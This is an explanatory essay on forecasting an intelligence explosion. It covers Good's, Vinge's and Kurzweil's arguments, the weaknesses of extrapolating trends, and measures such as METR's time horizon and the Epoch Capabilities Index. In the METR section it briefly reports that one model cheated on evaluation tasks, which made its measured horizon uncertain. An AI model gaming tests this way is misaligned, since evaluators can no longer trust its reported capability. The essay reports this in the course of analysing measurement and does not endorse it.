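# Can an intelligence explosion be forecast when extrapolated trends are fragile?

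## The claim that AI could speed up its own improvement

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that reinforces itself. AI systems would do AI research, the research would produce better AI systems, and those systems would do the research faster. Some researchers and companies think an intelligence explosion could begin within years. Others think this prediction makes the familiar mistake of extrapolating past progress too far. Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of argument supports the prediction, because the people who made the idea famous argued for it in different ways.

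### Good's argument and Vinge's date

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, that the process repeats. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI.

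Nothing here depends on how fast computers were improving in 1965. If the premises are right, the conclusion follows whether the first such machine arrives in 1980 or in 2180, and the argument gives no hint which. Good did offer a date, as a separate guess: more probably than not, someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the argument is no weaker for it. (Its "unquestionably" is open to attack on other grounds, such as the possibility that new ideas become steadily harder to find.)

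In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's loop with a trend. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then gave a more careful version, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left.

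Vinge based the date of his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. Like Good, he expected runaway progress to follow from feedback. Greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. Vinge used "Singularity" to name the point at which existing models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had reportedly used the word for a looser idea in the 1950s.

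Vinge also described what we would see if no runaway occurred. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off on that schedule. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes computing growth as fairly steady for the past decade or longer. That removes one obstacle Vinge had named, but it is not evidence that a runaway will follow.

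### Kurzweil's curves

For his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, where each step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upwards because speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

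The law generalises from charts like this one. Kurzweil argues that in any evolutionary process, including technology, each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes cheaper, it also attracts more money, so the growth rate itself grows. In his view, individual methods run out (he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019), but a new method then takes over and the larger trend continues. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace.

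Two dates come out of this. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected computers to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s; the usual figure is 2029. The Singularity itself is due in 2045. The research group AI Impacts has pieced together how Kurzweil reaches the second date, in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It goes roughly like this:

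1. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10^17 computations per second, and the world will spend about 10^12 dollars a year on computing.
2. Each year's new hardware will then perform at least 10^26 computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 computations per second, so a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
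4. A change of that size is profound enough to count as the Singularity.

AI Impacts finds the last step puzzling. Adding enough hardware each year to match all of humanity, starting in the early 2030s, already sounds disruptive enough, and the calculation doesn't show why a factor of a billion is needed.

A further difficulty with the third step is that the 2045 date requires the curve to keep steepening. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them into some fifteen years means one every six months. Yet in a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates while describing the graph behind most of these predictions as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic scale. His figures, 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion some eighty years later, imply one doubling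 about every eighteen months. If growth continues along that straight line, thirty doublings will take forty-five years, too long to reach 10^26 by 2045.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil describes machines redesigning themselves in faster and faster cycles, but he treats this feedback as something his formula for accelerating change already predicts. Feedback helps explain his curve, and he takes the date from the curve. Good's argument depends entirely on feedback, so it would be unaffected if computing stopped getting cheaper, whereas Kurzweil's dates would no longer hold. Good would be wrong if a machine better than any human at design turned out to be unable to improve much on itself, however well Kurzweil's chart had fitted up to that point.

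### What the terms mean

Writers on the subject use several terms as if they were interchangeable. A small invented example helps to separate them.

Suppose a lab releases a new AI model every 12 months. It spends four of those months writing code and eight running experiments and training the model on a fixed stock of chips. The current model takes over part of the programming and cuts the four months to two. Its successor, a better programmer, cuts them to one, and the model after that to two weeks. The interval between models falls from 12 months to 10, then 9, then 8.5. However good the programming gets, the interval will never fall below the eight months spent on experiments and training. If each model is about as big an improvement as the one before, the lab's rate of progress levels off at one and a half times what it was at the start.

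This lab has *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Ord uses the term broadly, for processes that explode, that only multiply the speed of progress, or that fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, points out that recursive self-improvement does not require a program that rewrites its own code. It also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

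Some people mean much more by "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it for an AI system that designs its own successor with full autonomy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. So one person can say that recursive self-improvement is under way while another says that nobody has achieved it, and both can be right because they are using different definitions.

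The lab lacks *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stop growing. To achieve it, the AI would also have to shorten the other eight months, perhaps by finding training methods that need less computation, and each gain would have to be large enough to make the next one come sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer to study this narrower question because, they say, people have used "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently.

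An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability caused by AI doing AI research. Definitions differ on how fast the growth must be. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth. A capability that doubled every year forever would meet only the second definition. *Take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether that takes weeks or decades.

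*Technological singularity* is the loosest of these terms. It refers to a point at which technological change outruns human foresight or control. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that it has become a common name for the intelligence explosion itself. In a mathematical model, a singularity of this kind is a definite date at which some quantity goes to infinity. Kurzweil's Singularity does not fit this definition, because its growth rates are enormous but always finite.

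### Efficiency, compute and kinds of growth

A lab can make a more capable model by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.5 a year and bigger budgets a factor of 2.5.

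*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues use three times a year as a cautious general figure and cite estimates as high as six. Multiplying the yearly growth in hardware, budgets and efficiency gives roughly a tenfold yearly rise in what they call effective compute.

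AI could speed up its own improvement most directly by making algorithms more efficient. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model of AI-assisted research, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same chips, and that AI then helps people find even better algorithms. Building chip factories and power stations takes longer than improving algorithms.

A quantity grows *exponentially* when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Growth is *super-exponential* when the percentage itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Super-exponential growth reaches infinity by a finite date, called a finite-time singularity, only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twenty-four months, so the quantity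 passes every finite level within two years. If the doublings instead take twelve months, then six, four, three, and so on (twelve divided by one, two, three, four), growth still eventually outpaces any exponential, but the intervals add up without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Ord argues that recent models of an intelligence explosion have tended to conflate these two cases.

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. He expects something to stop the process first, much as early exponential growth often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. A model that eventually fails can still describe a long and important period of growth.

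### AI's part in AI research in late 2026

AI already does much of this work. According to *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock-market listing states that Claude writes over 90% of the company's new code, and warns that AI may soon accelerate research enough to cross a threshold in the company's own policy. Anthropic also grades its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI fully autonomous). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the work measured by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI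 agents were working simultaneously on the company's most-used internal platform. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes newer companies, including one called Recursive, that exist expressly to build self-improving AI. Anthropic's figures measure how much AI participates in the work, and the invented lab above could have reported equally impressive ones without getting any faster than eight months per model.

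### Three views of the forecast

Some critics say that forecasting an intelligence explosion means extending a curve beyond the range where it holds. Other readers think this objection is misplaced because they never took the singularity for a forecast. They see it as an image of the limits of human foresight, with no date attached. Ord and Cunningham and colleagues instead set aside the long historical curves and ask under what conditions the feedback loop itself would accelerate. If researchers can measure those conditions, they can forecast from the mechanism, so long as they state how uncertain the measurements are.

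## The diet argument against extending a trend

Critics of intelligence-explosion forecasts often compare them to the reasoning of a dieter who loses two kilograms in the first month and calculates that, at this rate, they will weigh nothing in about four years. The comparison has no known author. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *Predicting AI*, mentions a similar one, in which a parent extends a newborn's growth curve and concludes that "my baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds". The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, similarly argues that the idea of runaway AI rests more on extrapolations and hypothetical scenarios than on observation.

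As an argument, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has improved along a curve so far.
2. The forecast of an intelligence explosion extends that curve into the future.
3. Curves of this kind bend sooner or later.
4. So the forecast is worthless.

The second premise is true of Kurzweil's argument but not of Good's, and anyone who argues as Good did can accept that no trend continues indefinitely.

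There is good evidence that exponential trends do bend. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, borrows his own illustration of exponential growth, lily pads that double their cover every few days. The pads fill the pond within weeks and then stop spreading because they have no room left. Kurzweil replies that technology escapes such limits by switching methods. The chapter answers with the history of human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Steam trains caught up by 1830, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets followed, each taking over from the last as Kurzweil's scheme requires. On 26 May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on the way back from the Moon. That record then stood for more than half a century, and no new method appeared that made going faster any easier.

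A series of new technologies can keep a trend going for a long time until the next one fails to arrive. The forecast can still have value, as the dieter's case shows.

### The dieter's sum

The dieter's straight line comes from a rule used in clinical practice. *Testing a proposed mathematical model of weight loss in women* describes this "3500-kcal rule", under which a person who eats 500 kilocalories (kcal) less a day loses a pound, or about 0.45 kg, each week. At that pace, a person who weighs 100 kg would lose about 24 kg a year and weigh nothing in a little over four years.

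The rule is just as wrong for people who overeat. *Dynamic Energy Balance* uses an example from the researchers Swinburn and Ravussin, in which a 75 kg man eats an extra 100 kcal a day, the equivalent of one biscuit. Under the rule, he would gain 4.7 kg every year and weigh about 265 kg after forty years.

A lighter body burns less energy, which the rule leaves out. Suppose each kilogram lost lowers the dieter's daily energy use by 22 kcal (a round figure, chosen for this example). After the dieter loses *L* kilograms, the daily shortfall is 500 − 22*L* kcal. A kilogram of lost weight supplies roughly 7,700 kcal, so the dieter loses (500 − 22*L*)/7,700 kg a day. On the first day this equals the old rule's rate. The loss then slows and stops at about 23 kg, when the body's lower energy use cancels the original 500 kcal shortfall. The dieter loses 15 kg in the first year, 5 kg in the second,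 and settles at 77 kg.

*Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (Hall, Sacks and colleagues, 2011) presents a much fuller model based on the same principle, which simulates how the body's energy use adapts as weight falls. In this model, a change of diet takes about a year to have half its eventual effect, compared with eight months in the one-line model above. People with more body fat lose more weight for the same cut in food and take longer to reach their new steady weight.

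Hall and colleagues' appendix, *Dynamic Mathematical Model of Body Weight Change in Adults*, adds a component for body fluids and for glycogen, the body's store of carbohydrate, because both change soon after a diet begins. *Weight Management for Athletes and Active Individuals* cites an experiment in which overweight people ate a quarter less than before. In the first four weeks they lost a pound for every 2,200 kcal of shortfall, and the figure approached 3,500 only after about six months. Dieters therefore start out ahead of the straight line and later fall behind it.

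The fixed rule is a crude but usable guide for a month or two. By the time it predicts that the dieter will weigh nothing, it is wrong by 77 kg. It fails because of a restoring feedback, which physiologists can measure and which grows stronger the further weight moves. Researchers responded to this failure by modeling the body, not by concluding that future weight is unknowable. Ola Wallengren, in *The 11th Nordic Nutrition Conference NNC2016* (2016), reports that the fixed rule drastically overestimates real changes in weight, and that dynamic models are becoming good enough for accurate predictions.

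### Brooks and the iPod

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave an expert version of the objection. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks (2017) called the mistake "exponentialism" and admitted to having made it. While raising money for the laboratory, he showed sponsors that the storage in an iPod costing $400 or less had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 in 2003 and 160 by 2007. He then extended the series a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory. Continued to 2017, the series gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256.

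Storage stopped doubling because a pocket device could already hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos, so adding more was not profitable. Brooks writes that an exponential can collapse when it hits a physical limit or when nobody has an economic reason to continue it.

The limit was already visible in 2004, when MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* made the same extrapolation more boldly. It took a single doubling, from 10 to 20 gigabytes, added twenty more doublings, and predicted that everyone would have 20 million gigabytes in their pocket by about 2024. Yet it also noted that an iPod could already store the average listener's entire music collection, though it assumed that collections would grow. Another of its extrapolations missed in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Based on the fall in costs since 1990, it projected that sequencing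 a person's whole genome would cost $32,000 in 2020, but by then the price was around $1,000 or less.

Besides citing curves that ended, Brooks explains why Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted fifty years and why it is approaching its end. A digital circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, and it can do this reliably with smaller and smaller parts until they hold so few electrons that quantum effects take over.

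Brooks had no comparable account of AI. Brooks considered the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "an isolated event" thirty years in the making, and thought no law governed when the next one would come. Later progress has weakened that judgement. Brooks wrote that computers able to label a photo as people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions easily, and the gains in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues measured continued for seven years after 2019.

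Expecting a trend to bend can mislead forecasters as badly as ignoring a bend. Piper's example is solar power. Installations grew by about 25 percent a year, but for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept forecasting that they would level off or even decline. Piper writes that the agency would have done better to draw a straight trend line. Sceptics about AI have a similar record. In another column, Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, Piper recalls experts who said that deep learning could never be used for programming, which became one of the strongest skills of language models. Solar growth will end one day, but knowing that didn't help the agency predict when, which is what people needed from a forecast.

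### Feedback that pushes the other way

The dieter's weight levels off because the feedback opposes further weight loss. If the dieter's body instead burned 22 kcal a day *more* for each kilogram lost, the daily shortfall would grow from 500 kcal to 720 after ten kilograms and 940 after twenty. The table shows the kilograms lost by three people who start at 100 kg with the same shortfall.

| Time on the diet | Shortfall stays at 500 kcal | Shortfall shrinks by 22 kcal per kg lost | Shortfall grows by 22 kcal per kg lost |
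|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 11.9 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| 1 year | 23.7 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| 2 years | 47.4 | 19.9 | nobody left after 19 months |

After a month, a bathroom scale would barely show a difference between the three. All the later difference comes from the feedback. The straight line is also wrong for the strange dieter, but because it underestimates the change. A critic who says only that the trend will change has not said whether progress will fall below the line or rise above it.

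AI research has both amplifying and restoring feedback. Good's loop pushes progress above the trend, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pulls it below. No simple measurement shows which effect is stronger. Comparing AI to a dieter assumes that the restoring feedback is stronger, as it is known to be in dieting.

Even the strange dieter must eventually stop losing weight, because weight can't fall below zero. AI progress must have a limit too, and what matters in practice is how high that limit is. In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, the author accepts that a ceiling set by the resources of the universe would come "a bit too late for us", but expects progress to flatten once AI reaches human levels of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". But a magnitude is a factor of ten, and a system with ten times human knowledge,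 copied onto many machines, could do a great deal before its successors stopped improving.

In January 2020, everybody who understood epidemics knew that the growth of Covid-19 would level off, at the latest when the virus had reached the whole population. Piper quotes an epidemiologist who asked at the time why Americans should fear something that had not yet killed anyone in their country. *Machines of Loving Grace* insists that exponentials end, but it also has a story that supports taking the growth seriously. Early in 2020, its author saw a graph projecting hundreds of thousands of American cases by the end of March and could hardly believe it, but found nothing wrong with it. Within weeks the growth had proved real. It did eventually slow, after the pandemic had shut down much of the world.

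For AI, the levels that matter might be the ability to do most paid work, to break into well-defended computer networks, or to run a research laboratory without people. If these levels lie below the ceiling, an S-curve reaches them just as an exponential does. The objection is strong only if the ceiling is low. Deciding whether it is low requires evidence about AI, because the fact that lily pads stop spreading when they fill a pond is not evidence of how high AI's ceiling is.

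### What licenses an extrapolation

Everyone has to extrapolate sometimes. A person who expects the Sun to rise tomorrow is extending a trend. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to say what separates good extrapolations from bad ones.

Goodman invented a colour word, "grue". To adapt his example, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2031, which the second implies will be blue.

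Goodman rejected the obvious objection to "grue", that its definition mentions a date, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise), would need to mention the date to define "green". The logical form of the words does not favour either vocabulary.

Fitting curves to data raises the same difficulty. One participant in the online discussion *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* points out that a polynomial can pass through every data point you have. Infinitely many other curves can too, and they diverge after the last point. The dieter's first month fits all three columns of the table. A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one continuation.

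Goodman thought the difference between "green" and "grue" came from their track records. People have successfully projected "green" many times and "grue" never, so "green" is *entrenched*. Knowing the mechanism helps in a similar way. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and nothing in the chemistry changes in 2030. This doesn't fully solve the riddle, because the laws of chemistry also rest on past observations, but they rest on far more of them than any single chart does.

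The riddle is also a problem for the critic. The claim that "curves of this kind bend" generalises from past cases to a future one, so a person who rejects all extrapolation cannot use it. The claim also leaves open what kind of curve AI progress is. AI progress belongs with the exponential trends, all of which end, but also with technologies that attract growing investment, such as solar panels. People kept predicting the end of the solar trend and were wrong for more than a decade.

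In practice, an extrapolation deserves more trust when it meets four conditions:

- Somebody understands what drives the trend. Piper argues that forecasting solar power well meant studying how manufacturers make the panels and why costs kept falling.
- The record is long. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, suggests that a trend about which we know nothing else should last, as a median guess, about as long again as it already has.
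- The forecast reaches only a short way beyond the record. The iPod forecast of 2004 stretched one observed doubling into twenty more.
- No limit lies close by, whether physical or economic.

How far a trend is extended matters especially for exponentials. Participants in the same online discussion compare them with other common approximations. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to its stretch, which works for small stretches. A fan working out where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant, which is fine because the ball comes back down. But exponential growth quickly carries a quantity out of the range in which the model holds, because ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand.

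A forecaster who knows what drives a trend also knows what to watch. Hall and colleagues applied their model to the rise of obesity in the United States. Heavier bodies burn more energy, which would have stopped the weight gain if food intake hadn't kept rising to match. The average daily surplus was only about 7 kcal, but the extra food needed to maintain the higher weight grew to about 215 kcal a day. Growth in spending has sustained the AI trend in a similar way. If training budgets continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost more than nine trillion in ten years. This counts against any forecast for the late 2030s that needs budgets to keep growing at this pace, but it is a much weaker objection to a forecast for 2028.

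By these conditions, it is reasonable to extend recent AI trends for a year or two, but not to 2045. Extending a trend is not quite the same as forecasting an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would change the shape of the curve once AI took over the research. The record comes mostly from years when people did that research, so it offers little evidence about what happens when they stop.

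Some of the people most worried about superintelligence also refuse to predict dates by extending a trend. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is easy to find a measure of AI that makes a straight line on a graph and extend it, but nobody knows which height on that line corresponds to a dangerous ability. This objection applies even if the trend continues unchanged.

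## What a graph of AI progress measures

Intelligence has no unit like the kilogram. Two kilograms is twice as much as one because two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram weight, but nobody can balance two AI systems against a more intelligent one. People who graph AI progress therefore have to choose something they can count, and their choice affects the shape of the curve. The two most common measures in arguments about an intelligence explosion are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

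### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. "Long" refers to the working time of a skilled human. The AI itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed.
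2. It pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
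5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

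The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On an early set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives several 50% horizons. Most are from METR (2026), which re-estimated its figures in January 2026 using a larger set of tasks. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher whose end-of-year forecast had begun to look too low by March.

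| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. None took more than 30 hours, according to a March note from METR (2026). METR also reports there that if a model fails a few very easy tasks, the best-fitting logistic curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon but tends to raise the 50% horizon.

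In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) puts the best model of that spring at 17 hours and mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more for later models.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 if it excluded them, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, so a forecaster could not reliably place the model on the graph.

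The slope of the trend is better established than its latest points, though it also depends on the tasks. With METR's original 170 tasks, horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days. With the 228 tasks of January 2026 they doubled every 131 days, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 100 and the faster one by about 330. (Which family of curves fits the points best is a separate problem.)

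### What a two-hour task is worth

METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the code, as a new employee would. Somebody who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, and METR says its human times are probably too long for that reason. If every time were three times too long, every horizon would be too. Correcting this would lower the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope, and at one doubling every 131 days, AI would reach any given horizon about seven months later. The error would be worse if newcomers lost proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, because the slope would also be wrong.

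Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. This criticism seems right about the length of the time horizons but too harsh about their upward trend. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

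OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents do its own researchers' work. It estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. So the task length at which agents succeed half the time was still below four hours on real research work, months after it had passed twelve hours on METR's chart. Length was also a poor guide to difficulty. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

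In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The first claim is well supported. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is hard to call slow progress, and OpenAI's messy tasks are probably a better guide than METR's tidy ones to whether AI research is speeding up.

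### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test for AI, is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between weak models that all score close to zero or strong models that all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method.

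Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another, *a*, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A computer then looks for the numbers that best fit all the models' actual scores.

Suppose *a* is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty. A newer model that scores 88% on the same test is two units more capable. The newer model scores 50% on a hard test, so the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. If a third model scores 88% on the hard test, it is four units more capable than the old model, even though the two never took the same test.

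Only differences between the numbers affect the predictions, so Epoch has to choose the zero and the size of a unit by convention, as Celsius did for temperature. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch's scores for three leading models: 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Because the zero is a convention, calling a model at 166 "two and a half percent better" than one at 162 is as meaningless as calling a 20 °C day twice as warm as a 10 °C day.

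The four-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can be converted into an equivalent increase in training computation, though. Cunningham and colleagues take a figure from Epoch's data which implies that multiplying training computation by some factor adds 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor to a model's ECI. Doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15, so the gap is equivalent to a little less than one doubling.

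Like any average, the index hides differences between subjects. Lee also reports separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If Epoch had included more programming tests and fewer mathematical ones, Fable 5.1 could have ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the index.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the index.

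### The same progress on different scales

Chess shows how much the scale matters. Players are usually rated in Elo points, which Ord points out are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. Strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten.

Imagine a chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year. The table compares each version with the first one, ignoring draws.

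| Year | Elo gained | Strength compared with year 0 | Games won against the year 0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The first measure gives a straight line, the second an exponential and the third a curve that has almost stopped rising, though all three describe the same program winning the same games. Ord has seen papers claim that chess, unlike other fields, improves only linearly, when the same improvement could equally well be called exponential.

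The same problem affects the ECI. If training computation grows by the same factor every year, the index rises in a straight line. But Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the ECI, and on that definition the same models improve exponentially. Someone could therefore use the same data to show, accurately, either steady or explosive progress.

A graph of AI progress can reach infinity because of the scale it uses. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure that here means how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and that rate drops by two percentage points each year. Its reliability climbs steadily from 90% to 92%, 94%, 96%, 98% and finally 100%. Measured in tasks per mistake, the same progress is 10, 12.5, about 17, 25, 50 and then infinity. A graph of tasks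 per mistake would therefore show a finite-time singularity after five years, when the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, which is impressive but not paradoxical.

Ord compares this with the early study of black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained one singularity at the hole's outer boundary and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the boundary came from their choice of coordinates, and that no choice would remove the one at the centre.

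METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR sets, however long. But it might still be unable to learn on the job as people do or to come up with anything original, and some other system might do harder tasks with far less computation.

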